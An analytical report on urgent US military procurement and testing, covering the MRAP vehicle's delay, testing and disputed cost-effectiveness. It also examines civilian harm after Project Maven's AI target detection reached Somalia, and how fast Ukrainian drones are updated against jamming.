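The Army and the Marine Corps each developed their own mine roller, a heavy attachment that a vehicle pushes ahead of it to set off pressure-triggered bombs before the crew reaches them. JIEDDO paid for all or part of both. The Marine version cost about $85,000 and the Army's between $77,000 and $225,000. Officials disagreed about which worked better, and the Pentagon had not tested them side by side, although crews were using both.

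Some of these problems arose because units served for a limited time and then went home. In 15 of the 45 projects in the 2012 audit, officials reported problems because units had rotated, and the unit that received equipment was not always the one that had asked for it. Soldiers who never saw the original request would have difficulty judging whether the equipment met it.

The Army did better than the joint system. Its Test and Evaluation Command sent forward operational assessment teams to Iraq and Afghanistan to observe equipment in use and collect data and opinions from the soldiers who had it. Its officials also monitored the joint projects the Army sponsored. They shared what they learned, but GAO found the information too specific to the Army for joint leaders to judge whether a piece of equipment had met the need across the theater or was worth keeping.

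In 31 of the 45 projects GAO reviewed in 2012, the developers had sent a representative to the theater or planned to. The median delivery time was 7.5 months for projects whose developers had worked with Central Command to refine the request, and 16 months for those whose developers had not. Better communication may explain part of the difference, but officers may also have given more attention to projects that were already going well.

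### The armored vehicle that waited two years

The largest urgent purchase was the MRAP, the armored vehicle that Marine commanders in Iraq requested in February 2005. It accounted for about $40 billion of the $76.9 billion. Its V-shaped hull, which protects the crew from blasts underneath, used technology that South African designers had developed long before. *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008), a report by the Department of Defense Inspector General, found that the Pentagon knew before the insurgency began in 2003 that the flat-bottomed Humvee was vulnerable to mines and that better vehicles were available, but went into Iraq without them.

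The Inspector General's staff found that the request for 1,169 vehicles went to the Marine Corps Combat Development Command, where a working group discussed the cost, the reliability of the few similar vehicles already in Iraq, and whether such vehicles suited a force that has to deploy quickly. One version of the group's paper recommended buying a limited number at once. In June 2005 the Commandant of the Marine Corps decided to replace every Humvee in the theater with a better-armored model, the M1114. The working group last briefed senior officers on the MRAP request on August 8. The auditors found no record of later work on the request, and in November 2006 an information technology specialist closed the file.

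Nobody had formally rejected the request. The Commandant told the auditors that the Humvee decision was never meant to stop work on the MRAP. The Combat Development Command had apparently treated the Humvee as an urgent solution to both needs.

The officer who signed the request later defended the Humvee decision, saying that the M1114 had met the threat at the time and that a new vehicle within two to five years would have been soon enough. The Inspector General pointed out that the officer's written request was for the vehicles urgently, as a first priority. The defense has some merit, because most attacks before the request had hit vehicles from the side. But the officer had submitted the request expecting insurgents to find a way to counter the M1114. They did, and in the summer of 2006 they increased their use of mines under vehicles.

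Franz Gayl, a science adviser to the Marine Corps, accused it of gross mismanagement, and the watchdog group POGO says his complaints started the investigation. The Inspector General found that the Combat Development Command failed to complete the required process but found no criminal negligence.

The Marine Corps could move faster when the purchase was small. In December 2003 its forces asked for mine-resistant vehicles for engineers, and 27 were in the field by October 2004. Buying more than a thousand while the money was going to Humvees required a decision by senior leaders, and that request never reached them.

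### Building and testing at once

In May and July 2006, commanders tried again through the joint process, asking first for 185 vehicles and then for 1,000 more. This time the request led to a program. *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan 2009), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reports that 21 months passed between the original request and the first contract, in November 2006. The first vehicles arrived three months later. The wait for a contract took up nearly two-thirds of the roughly 33 months between the original request and October 2007, when the military had enough vehicles in service to declare a first operational capability.

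On May 2, 2007, the Secretary of Defense made the MRAP the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. The vehicle also received a rating that required suppliers to fill its orders before others. The Army lifted a restriction on foreign armor steel, and the Pentagon paid to expand steel and tire production.

No single company could build enough vehicles, so the Marine Corps, which ran the purchase for all the services, gave contracts to nine companies and ordered four test vehicles from each. One company could not deliver its vehicles in time, and another's vehicles did not meet the minimum requirements. Five of the remaining seven eventually received almost all the orders.

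Engineers ran the developmental tests in three overlapping phases. In the first, they tested blast protection and basic driving, with a limited trial by users. In the second, they raised the blast standard, drove the vehicles farther and added radios and other electronics. The third phase covered newer and more powerful threats and a 12,000-mile endurance run. Operational tests, in which soldiers, sailors and marines carried out simulated missions, began while the second and third phases were still going on. Program officials said they based each round of orders partly on the latest results.

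Deliveries ran far ahead of the tests, as figures from GAO and Sullivan show:

| Date | State of testing | Vehicles delivered so far |
|---|---|---|
| February 2007 | Not yet begun | 10 |
| September 2007 | First phase complete, second and third under way | 871 |
| March 2008 | Operational tests under way | 6,997 |
| May 2008 | Operational tests complete for four makers, not for the fifth | 9,121 |

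Most of the designs passed the blast tests of the first phase, so this heavy concurrency did not end as it did with the missile interceptors of 2010, when ten more of a failed design already existed. Engineers tested both blast protection and driving in every phase, but the plan emphasized crew protection so that the military could quickly identify the vehicles that met that requirement. A hull that fails under a mine kills the crew, but the military can still modify a vehicle that handles badly or breaks down, or keep it off certain roads. The early tests also eliminated two makers' vehicles before the largest orders. GAO counted 110 vehicles from those two companies that would never reach the troops, less than 1% of the 14,173 on order.

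The vehicles that did reach them had faults. Some makers' designs needed changes on the production line, and some vehicles needed repairs after delivery. A design change could mean refitting thousands of vehicles already built, and further tests then had to confirm that the corrections worked and caused no new problems. Details of the faults were classified, so the public record does not show how many vehicles had each one or how long crews drove them before they were fixed.

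The best public figures on the update cycle cover the fitting of radios, jammers and displays. The government did this work itself at a Navy facility in Charleston, South Carolina, so that the makers could deliver bare vehicles sooner. There were 27 main layouts, and workers had to check that the devices did not interfere with one another. In one maker's vehicles, they had to remove the equipment rack, turn it 90 degrees and put it back. The first ten vehicles waited about two weeks for work to start and then took another two weeks to finish. A year later, in the first week of March 2008, workers processed 276 vehicles in an average of under ten days each, with less than two days for the installation itself. Learning by doing worked here because every mistake was visible in the workshop and repeating one only caused delay.

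When the operational tests ended in June 2008, the Army Evaluation Center rated all the MRAP vehicles survivable, but effective and suitable only "with limitations". They were large and heavy, they moved poorly off the road, their weapons could not cover some areas around them, and the crew could not see out well. A survey of more than 300 soldiers in the field found them satisfied overall. They liked the MRAP for convoys and route clearance but thought it a poor vehicle for long operations off the road or for patrols in narrow streets, although the smallest version was intended mainly for cities.

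The war in Afghanistan made the off-road problem more serious, and the Pentagon bought a separate all-terrain version of the MRAP. As the Americans added armor, insurgents built larger bombs and used charges that could penetrate heavy plate. Protecting the MRAP against these would make it even heavier and might make it handle even worse. Some faults came from the weight that protected the crew, so no quick fix could remove them.

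### Whether the MRAP is a model

Sullivan judged the purchase a success that other programs could copy only in part. They could use proven technology, ask for little beyond the essentials, make companies compete, and have the government fit the equipment. But they could not all be the Pentagon's first priority or count on the kind of emergency money from Congress that paid for most of the roughly $22.7 billion spent on procurement by 2009.

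In SLDinfo's *Is the MRAP Acquisition a Model for Acquisition, Rapid or Otherwise?* (2009), Robbin Laird and Robert Johnson accepted that the troops needed the vehicles at once but called the mixed fleet a nightmare to maintain. It was also hard to hand over to the Iraqi army, because even the Americans struggled to keep it running. Some companies had spent their own money on parts and finished vehicles to be ready for an order for the Afghan version. A single competitor won it, and the others were left with the stock. Laird and Johnson expected those companies to be more cautious next time.

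Laird and Johnson's objection about maintenance is well supported. The first contracts assumed a small fleet with a short life and maintenance by the makers. The fleet grew to more than 15,000 vehicles with an expected life of 15 years, and the Army alone had to maintain designs from five manufacturers. GAO notes that development and production usually account for only about 28% of a weapon's lifetime cost. But a slower competition that ended with one standard vehicle would have left crews in Humvees for longer, and Laird and Johnson do not estimate the resulting casualties. Their criticism applies better to what the Pentagon did after the first few thousand vehicles, when it could have planned for a longer war.

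### Fielding before or against a test verdict

The military had at least some test results before it placed its largest MRAP orders. It had less evidence for the Husky Mounted Detection System, an experimental vehicle-mounted device for finding buried bombs. The command in Afghanistan endorsed the request for the device in October 2007, and the first ones took more than a year to reach the troops. In a report cited by GAO, the Inspector General found that JIEDDO decided to produce the device in large numbers before determining whether it was effective and suitable in operations.

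Some equipment used in the wars had been tested and had received poor reports. In October 2001 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reported that the Predator surveillance drone was neither operationally effective nor operationally suitable. Among other problems, it performed poorly in bad weather and located targets inaccurately. Armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan that same month, and the drone became one of the best-known weapons of the war.

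DOT&E had compared the Predator with the Air Force's written requirements. Commanders compared it with what they had, and few other aircraft could watch one place for most of a day. Both judgments could be correct, so this history does not justify ignoring testers, although people often cite it as a reason to do so. The report also remained useful to crews, who could plan around the weather limits and targeting errors it described.

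The Air Force faced a similar choice over Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras carried in pods under Reaper drones that could film an area the size of a town. In a draft memo at the end of 2010, its own testers judged the system not operationally effective and recommended against fielding it until engineers had fixed its faults. The memo leaked in January 2011. The Air Force replied that it was already correcting the problems, and sent the system to Afghanistan that year. Unlike Angel Fire, Gorgon Stare arrived with a written list of its defects, so commanders could know what was wrong with it.

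Congress has tried to make sure that such a list exists. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2007 amended the law on operational testing to require DOT&E to report to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress when the Pentagon puts a major program into operational use before the decision on full production. These early fielding reports set out what the tests have established so far, which may be very little, and they do not stop the fielding. Much of the equipment that units urgently requested also costs too little to count as a major program. Angel Fire cost about $34.5 million, while a program normally qualified as major at $365 million for development or $2.19 billion for procurement.

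### Counting days and counting lives

The Inspector General's inquiry was prompted by an allegation that Marines had died because of inaction on the MRAP. The audit's stated objective was to determine whether officials had responded appropriately and on time, and the auditors could date almost every step of the vehicle's history. To estimate how many deaths inaction had caused, they would have needed to know how crews in Humvees would have fared in MRAPs on the same roads in the same months.

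A fall in casualties after MRAPs arrived would not by itself show that the vehicles saved lives, because the Marine Corps introduced other defenses around the same time and the war itself was changing. The Corps began installing thousands of radio jammers in May 2006, first used its mine rollers in Iraq that October and added surveillance towers in February 2007, the month the first MRAPs came off the production line.

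## Before-and-after comparisons of armored vehicles and AI detection

The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan (not the GAO director of the same surname) tried to separate the MRAP's effect on deaths from the effects of other changes in Iraq. In 2026 Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm from airstrikes, made a simpler comparison for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses image-recognition software to find people and vehicles in drone footage.

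### Who got the vehicles first

The Army sent its first MRAPs to units in the heaviest fighting. As Rohlfs and Sullivan point out in *The MRAP Boondoggle* (2012), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, a simple comparison between units with and without MRAPs therefore makes the vehicles look worse than they were. Comparing a unit's losses before and after it received MRAPs makes them look better than they were, because roadside bomb attacks fell sharply while the vehicles were arriving.

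Suppose a battalion in a dangerous district loses six soldiers in the six months before it gets MRAPs and three in the six months after. A nearby battalion in equal danger keeps its Humvees, and its deaths fall from six to four over the same period because the war has calmed. The MRAPs then saved about one life, not the three suggested by the first battalion's before-and-after figures. Comparing the MRAP battalion with a Humvee battalion in a quiet area that lost one soldier in each period would instead make the MRAP look deadly, because the MRAP battalion had three times as many deaths in the second period.

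### Deaths in 424 Army units

For *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations* (2011), Rohlfs and Sullivan obtained restricted records on casualties, vehicles and troops for about a fifth of the Army's battalions in one theater. The Pentagon let them publish only if they left out the names of the vehicles and the country, but Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012) reports that the data cover Iraq from May 2004 to March 2010. The final sample had 3,673 monthly observations of 424 units.

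They sorted the vehicles into light (such as unarmored Humvees), medium (such as factory-armored Humvees) and heavy (such as MRAPs). With transport, fuel and maintenance, three years of use cost about $143,000 for a light vehicle, $345,000 for a medium one and $780,000 for a heavy one. Then they fitted an equation of this form to each unit's deaths in each month:

deaths = m × medium + h × heavy + v × all vehicles + unit effect + province-month effect + other factors

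Since the equation holds the total number of vehicles constant, m is the effect of replacing a light vehicle with a medium one, and h is the effect of replacing a light vehicle with a heavy one. The effect of replacing a medium vehicle with a heavy one is h − m. The unit effect accounts for lasting differences between battalions, such as one having a more dangerous job. The province-month effect accounts for anything that made a province more or less violent for everyone in it that month.

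Rohlfs and Sullivan ran seven versions with different adjustments and preferred the three that included unit effects. These are the results for infantry, in deaths per month for every 100 vehicles replaced:

| Main adjustments | Medium in place of light | Heavy in place of medium |
|---|---|---|
| Unit effects and a smooth trend over time | 0.084 fewer ($9.1 million per life saved) | 0.010 fewer ($97.8 million per life saved) |
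| Unit effects and province-month effects | 0.357 fewer ($1.1 million) | 0.051 more |
| The same, plus a separate trend for each unit | 0.427 fewer ($1.8 million) | 0.152 more |

They called a vehicle cost-effective if it saved lives for $7.5 million or less each, a common estimate of what preventing one death is worth. Medium vehicles met that threshold in two of the three versions and heavy vehicles in none. To meet it, 100 heavy vehicles would have had to prevent about 0.161 more deaths a month than 100 medium ones.

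The *Foreign Affairs* essay reported one life saved for every seven medium vehicles bought. That figure fits the two larger estimates if a vehicle lasts three years, but the smallest estimate implies one life saved for every 33 vehicles. None of the three estimates is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so even the case for medium armor is less certain than the essay suggests.

Support units gained little or nothing from either kind of armor. In armored and cavalry units, six of the seven versions showed more deaths with heavy vehicles than with light ones. Rohlfs and Sullivan thought this strange and suggested that these units had used the new vehicles in place of tanks and other tracked vehicles.

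The heavy vehicles, or MRAPs, also arrived late, when there were few deaths left for them to prevent. Army casualties in Iraq peaked in June 2007, assuming the data begin in May 2004. The Army still counted no heavy vehicles there in October 2007, then 423 in January 2008 and 8,500 in May 2009. The average medium vehicle was in a unit that had casualties on 0.44 days a month, compared with only 0.10 for the average heavy vehicle.

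Rohlfs and Sullivan roughly estimated the results if the heavy vehicles had faced the average level of violence for the whole period, about four times higher than the level they actually faced. Each life saved would have cost between $1.4 million and $4.1 million, well within their limit. They call this evidence only "very suggestive", and it assumes that the benefit of armor rises in proportion to the violence. Still, the estimate makes the study a poor argument against buying MRAPs quickly. Vehicles that arrived in 2008 may have saved few lives because they came after the worst of the fighting, and might have saved many in 2006. The study has no estimate for the Marines, who had asked for MRAPs in 2005, or for Afghanistan.

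### The Pentagon's survival figures

The Pentagon's MRAP program office gave a far higher estimate, crediting the vehicle with saving 40,000 lives in both wars. The Army had about 2,400 deaths in Iraq over the 71 months of the study. Rohlfs and Sullivan suspected that the office had counted everyone riding in an MRAP during an attack as a life saved. That would be correct only if every attack would have killed everyone inside a Humvee, but most attacks hurt nobody.

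Casualty rates for each type of vehicle are more informative. According to Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math*, the rate of deaths and injuries one year into the program was 6% for troops in MRAPs, 15% in Abrams tanks and 22% in up-armored Humvees. In 2012 Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, claimed that troops in MRAPs were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than troops in Humvees. That can't be true if the 22% rate is roughly right for explosions, because at least 78% of the troops in Humvees survived. Carter may have meant that troops in MRAPs were 14 times less likely to die. Franz Gayl, the Marine Corps adviser who had complained about the delay, cited Inspector General figures of four or five deaths in armored Humvees for each death in MRAPs under similar attacks.

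Christopher Lamb of the National Defense University, who had defended the purchase with Sally Scudder, returned to the 6% and 22% figures in *Tell-Tale MRAPS* (2017). He objected that the economists had measured effectiveness by deaths and ignored the wounded, and argued that replacing a vehicle full of experienced soldiers costs more than an MRAP. The first objection is partly right, since the main results leave out injuries, but the 2011 paper estimated them separately. For infantry, medium vehicles prevented roughly two injuries for each life saved, while the estimates for heavy vehicles were too erratic to be useful. His second argument is weaker, since $7.5 million for one life would already buy about 12 MRAPs.

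The MRAP program office gave a different reason for rejecting the study. *MRAP Money* (Bertuca, 2012) quotes the office's spokeswoman as saying that the economists had not seen the classified results of hundreds of tests or data collected in the war. Those results might well show that an MRAP protects its crew better in an explosion, which Rohlfs and Sullivan already accept.

Gayl disagrees with Rohlfs and Sullivan about whether better protection in an explosion means fewer deaths overall. In *Incomplete Rohlfs–Sullivan Analysis of the Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles* (2013), Gayl criticized them for not examining what had killed each soldier or how well each vehicle protected its crew. Rohlfs and Sullivan replied in *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles* (2013) that counting deaths per attack misses changes in behavior.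 Insurgents may turn from bombing vehicles to shooting at soldiers on foot, and troops who feel safer may take more risks. Deaths per attack on vehicles would then fall even if the unit lost as many people as before.

Counting all of a unit's deaths avoids that problem but creates another. Gayl believed that MRAPs had led insurgents to attack less often and use up their bombs faster. If he was right, nearby units in Humvees benefited too, and comparing neighboring units would miss that benefit. If insurgents instead shifted their attacks to less protected units nearby, the same comparison would overstate the MRAP's benefit.

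Rohlfs and Sullivan also claimed too confidently that their adjustments covered all the changes in tactics and fighting that Gayl had listed. A province-month effect does not correct for a commander who gives MRAPs to one battalion because it is about to enter a worse district of the same province. They also did not know exactly where units were. They inferred each unit's province from where its casualties occurred, and could not identify it in 22% of cases.

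Gayl also found that the vehicle count missed some MRAPs that had reached the Army outside its main tracking system. Rohlfs and Sullivan conceded this but thought the numbers too small to matter. Gayl put the number at perhaps 350 by month 42 of the data, compared with a later peak of 8,500.

Good evidence shows that a crew hitting a bomb was safer in an MRAP than in a Humvee. The evidence that replacing armored Humvees with MRAPs saved few additional lives is weaker and applies to the Army in Iraq after violence had fallen.

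### Project Maven in Somalia

The data on Project Maven, which US forces also used in the 2026 war with Iran, are much thinner. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), a study that Airwars published with the Intercept, Namir Shabibi takes the dates of Maven's first combat use from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The military introduced the software in Iraq and Syria in December 2017, and it reached Baledogle, an air base in Somalia used by American special forces fighting the insurgent group al-Shabaab, the same month.

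The software was immature. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept's version of the study, gives Manson's figures for the first models. Their detection accuracy was below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. They may have done better in Somalia, because the developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Manson also writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" in Somalia as in better-known wars. That can only refer to risks for the military, since a mistaken strike is just as dangerous to people there.

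Airwars compared the two years before December 2017 with the two years after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi found that civilian harm had increased and that there was no evidence that AI had reduced it or made targeting more accurate.

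Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher death rate per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be due to chance. With so few strikes, a rise that large would appear about one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

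The counts depend heavily on local reports because the US military has acknowledged very little harm. Internal documents obtained by The Intercept (2020) show that US Africa Command tracked seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The command acknowledged no civilian casualties for that year.

Airwars grades the allegations it collects, and its *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents that had at least "fair" reporting or were confirmed by the military. The Maven comparison has a minimum of 104 deaths in only four of those years, so it probably includes allegations with weaker support, or incidents that Airwars added or upgraded later. This matters most if the quality of reporting changed between the two periods.

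### Looser rules and secret records

Shabibi names several other possible causes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more.

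Policy alone could explain a large rise in strikes. According to Common Dreams, the United States launched 48 strikes in Somalia during President Obama's eight years, 63 in 2019 alone under Trump, and 51 during President Biden's four years. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports 124 strikes in 2025, after Trump returned to office and again lifted restrictions. The Pentagon kept Maven under Biden, so the software does not easily explain the fall in strikes during those years.

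Maven may still have contributed, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up strikes. Deaths per strike could then hide part of its effect, much as casualties per attack can mislead about the MRAP. If software makes each strike slightly more accurate but leads to twice as many strikes, more civilians may die.

The data cannot show whether Maven made strikes safer or more dangerous, because the number of strikes it assisted remains classified and the Pentagon rarely discloses which ones used AI. If Maven assisted one strike in ten and halved the civilian harm in those, total harm would fall by only about 5%, which is too little to detect in 153 strikes. Claims that AI has already made strikes safer lack evidence, but that lack is weak evidence that Maven made them more dangerous.

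Shabibi does describe one strike in which Maven played a part, during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who told NPR that they were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of civilian harm. If his account is true, the software detected a real vehicle, and the mistake was to treat the people in it as enemies.

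### What a better comparison would need

In early 2008 the Army did not have enough MRAPs, a type of heavy armored vehicle, for every unit in Iraq. It could have learned how well they worked by drawing lots to decide which battalions got them first. Just as many vehicles would have been in use, and the units that waited would have differed from the others only by chance. The lottery would have had to be limited to units in similar danger and with equal need, because commanders would have been right to refuse one between a unit on a quiet base and a unit on a road full of bombs. Researchers would also have had to count injuries, deaths among troops on foot and losses in neighboring units.

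For Maven, researchers would need a record of each strike showing whether the software flagged the target, which version was running, whether analysts had already seen the target, and which rules applied. They could then compare assisted and unassisted strikes under the same rules. They would also need to identify strikes that would not have happened without the software, because those count toward its total effect. They could start by separating out the months between the change of rules and Maven's arrival, which the Airwars comparison counts as "before". Engineers could also run the early models on old drone footage to measure how often they were wrong, but this would not show how officers acted on the results.

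All of this requires reliable information on whom the strikes killed. Congress requires the Pentagon to review allegations of civilian harm. In the review released in August 2026, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Such reviews would be much more useful if they included whether AI had helped select each target. But in 2025, Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm for Somalia, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

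## Field studies of the drone update cycle in Ukraine

When a drone crew in Ukraine loses video from its drone or control of it, the crew can describe the failure to an engineer the same day. Researchers have gone to Ukraine to learn how quickly such reports lead to a better drone, relying mostly on interviews. For *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy interviewed 38 Ukrainians and Australians, including front-line soldiers, manufacturers and officials. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026) describes a January 2026 visit to a workshop where an elite Ukrainian unit assembles its own drones. People who agree to such interviews and visits tend to come from well-organized units and successful companies, so the cycle probably works less well elsewhere.

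### How a fix reaches a crew

Much of this work concerns FPV (first-person view) drones, small, cheap attack drones that pilots steer using video from an onboard camera. Most depend on two radio links, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying the video back. Russian jammers transmit noise to block one of these links, and they are more effective near the target, where the drone is closer to the jammer than to its pilot.

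A crew that starts losing drones can report the problem within its unit or directly to the manufacturer. Many units have their own technicians, and some have a laboratory. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) visited a brigade's drone lab whose staff talked to pilots every day and told manufacturers about changes in Russian technology. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk (2026), of the Snake Island Institute, a defense research center in Kyiv, say in *Inside Ukraine’s Battlefield Innovation Loop* that a platoon commander can send the manufacturer a 15-second video of the failure over the messaging app Signal and, if all goes well, get a software patch or a modified part within days. Some manufacturers send service teams to the front to find the fault.

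The best manufacturers build their drones in or near Ukraine and update the software over the air. Slower ones keep a batch's design unchanged for months and test on their own ranges with their own pilots. According to Buchatskiy and Honcharuk, these tend to be companies that sell mainly to Western governments and so have little to gain from responding to a Ukrainian platoon's feedback.

Schwennesen and colleagues describe one fix for Russian jamming in detail. Until 2024, Russian troops brought down large numbers of FPV drones by using portable jammers to disrupt the command link. Small teams of Ukrainian programmers then modified free civilian software for the drone's radio receiver and flight controller. The new versions, called MILELRS and MILBETA, encrypted the commands and could switch channels automatically when one was jammed. They ran on the civilian parts that crews already had,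 so crews did not have to wait for new parts to be manufactured.

Ukrainian units adopted the software widely in spring 2024, and Schwennesen and colleagues say drones stopped falling out of the sky. They give no loss rates, but Russian forces switched to jamming the video link, which suggests that attacking the commands no longer worked as well.

The second round was harder for Ukrainian engineers, who moved the video to frequencies crowded with satellite signals, or sent it through a relay drone, which makes the picture worse. Digital video resists jamming better than analog but costs more and has a longer delay. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen describes the same workshop visit and notes that a delay of 100 milliseconds instead of 20 can decide whether an attack succeeds. Each fix also left technicians at the front with more to configure.

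Other changes reduce the need for a radio link. In 2024, both sides began using FPV drones controlled through long fiber-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect. Terminal guidance software steers a drone onto a chosen target over the last part of its flight, so the drone can continue after jamming has cut off the pilot. Some makers have started using radio beacons on the ground for navigation because jamming makes satellite signals unreliable along the front.

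Soldiers can use some countermeasures without help from engineers. In the Kursk region, Ukrainian soldiers hid among trees, where fiber-optic drones had to fly slowly to avoid snagging their cables, and shot the drones down with shotguns.

### The P1-SUN interceptor, version by version

Nobody publishes a dated list of the radio changes in FPV drones, because the list would help Russian forces jam them. Changes to interceptor drones are better documented in public because their makers announce new versions at trade shows. One interceptor, the P1-SUN from the Ukrainian company SkyFall, chases and destroys Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities.

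Kohanets's *Ukrainian Drone Maker SkyFall Unveils P1-SUN Shahed Interceptor At Dubai Airshow 2025* covers the P1-SUN's first showing abroad, and Militarnyi's *P1-SUN Long* describes a version with new guidance software. The dates for the third version, the Jetkiller, come from Breaking Defense (2026) and Zaikova's *“SkyFall” introduced a new version of the P1-SUN interceptor drone*.

| Date | Version | What was new |
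|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | P1-SUN enters use | 3D-printed body, up to 310 km/h |
| June 2026 | P1-SUN Long, shown in Paris | Software that finds a target up to 1 km away and guides the drone to it |
| July 2026 | P1-SUN Jetkiller, shown at Farnborough | Up to 370 km/h, to catch jet-powered Shaheds |
| August 2026 | Planned start of mass production of the Jetkiller | |

SkyFall says that it designed the Jetkiller in three months at the military's request and that the drone had shot down jet-powered Shaheds before it was unveiled. By comparison, the Pentagon's urgent projects for Iraq and Afghanistan typically took about a year after validation, though many of them involved larger and more complicated equipment.

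But the three months began when SkyFall started work, around April 2026, and Russia was already using jet-powered drones by then. In response to those drones, a rival company, Wild Hornets, had begun a faster version of its Sting interceptor in early 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Wild Hornets working on Sting 2.0 C-UAS interceptor*. The cycle probably took at least half a year from the appearance of the threat to mass production.

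First versions take longer. Wild Hornets posted a video of a high-speed prototype in September 2024. When Unmanned Airspace published *Wild Hornets’ Sting interceptor reaches 315 km/h* in mid-2025, the Sting had been at the front for only about two months. The prototype had reached 325 km/h, slightly faster than the combat version at the time. In 2026 the company added a system that lets pilots control the Sting remotely. *More than 9,000 Russian Shahed and Gerbera drones destroyed with Sting interceptors* reports that the company credits the system with much of the recent rise in interceptions.

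### What the claims about speed measure

People involved in the war describe cycles of anything from a week to six months. They are often talking about different things.

The three-month figure dates to a late 2023 conference in Poland that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit held with Brave1, the Ukrainian government's program to support military technology companies. An attendee described the conference for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. More recent claims come from soldiers in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian troops lay out what defense companies get wrong—and right* (2026) and from a Kyiv forum covered in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*.

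| Claim | Who makes it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the drone maker TAF Industries, 2026 | Changes to products, of an unspecified kind |
| 2–4 weeks | Molloy, on makers working with Brave1 | New versions of hardware |
| 30–40 days | Molloy | The time from a new capability to the enemy's countermeasure |
| 3 months | Participants at the 2023 conference | The "innovation cycle" on the battlefield |
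| 3–6 months | Artem Moroz of Brave1 | How long an advanced technology stays useful |
| 3–5 months | Two Ukrainian soldiers, 2026 | How long a company gets to prove a product |
| "Several months" | Maria Berlinska of the Dignitas Foundation, 2026 | Change in front-line technology as a whole |
| 6 months | Head of a naval drone company, 2025 | The average innovation cycle |
| 6 months | A participant in Molloy's study | The wait between ordering a drone and receiving it |

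The one-week claim comes from Yakovenko's reply to the head of Rheinmetall, a German arms company, who in March 2026 compared Ukrainian drone making to playing with Legos. Yakovenko said that Ukrainian firms release changes weekly, while European ones need three to five years to certify a minor upgrade. Weekly changes are believable for software, but much less so for the body or motor of a drone that TAF produces at up to 100,000 a month, since each change would disrupt the production line.

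At the 2023 conference, several participants said that a drone that worked three months earlier might no longer be useful. This reflects the speed of Russian countermeasures as much as the speed of Ukrainian makers. Another speaker, talking about testing, boasted that Ukraine does in three days what takes NATO three months or three years. The UNITED24 headline attributes the 2026 warning to Ukraine's military, but the statement about several months came from Berlinska, who heads the Victory Drones project.

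If the figures of 30 to 40 days for a countermeasure and six months for delivery are both right, the two sides go through four to six rounds of measure and countermeasure while a drone is on order, so it will be out of date when it arrives, even if its maker did everything well. This explains why almost no drone flies in its original form, as the same participant in Molloy's study said, and why brigades employ technicians to take new drones apart and rebuild them. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence now has a procedure that allows units to dismantle unmanned systems for parts before they enter service.

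Software changes and repairs in the unit's workshop are therefore the quickest parts of the Ukrainian update cycle, while orders and factory production are much slower. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) found the same in defenses against drones, where units often developed new methods faster than formal procurement could respond.

A crew without a good workshop gets much less out of this arrangement. It has to use what arrives or wait for a manufacturer to adopt another unit's solution. This sometimes happens, as with the Pavuk, a drone with a range of more than 50 km that began in the 3rd Assault Brigade's laboratory and was later mass-produced by a company.

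### Approval without a state test

A new weapon normally has to go through codification, a form of official registration, before the Ukrainian military can buy it. Ukrinform's *Ministry of Defense greenlights operation of several new drones* reported that a simplified scheme had cut approval from months to several days. A Cabinet resolution then allowed commanders to buy small drones and jammers without complicated approvals, according to The Kyiv Independent.

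In 2026 the government went further, with rules described in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*. A company can register a product even if the military has not confirmed a need for it, and the company approves its own technical specifications. For drones and short-range jammers, it also issues its own quality certificate, with no additional state inspection. According to the law firm Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*, the contractor takes full responsibility for the product's safety, technical condition and promised performance.

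The maker therefore does the developmental testing alone, against a standard it wrote. A certificate can show that a drone flies for the 20 minutes the maker promised, but not that 20 minutes is enough or that the drone will work near a Russian jammer. Most operational testing takes place in combat.

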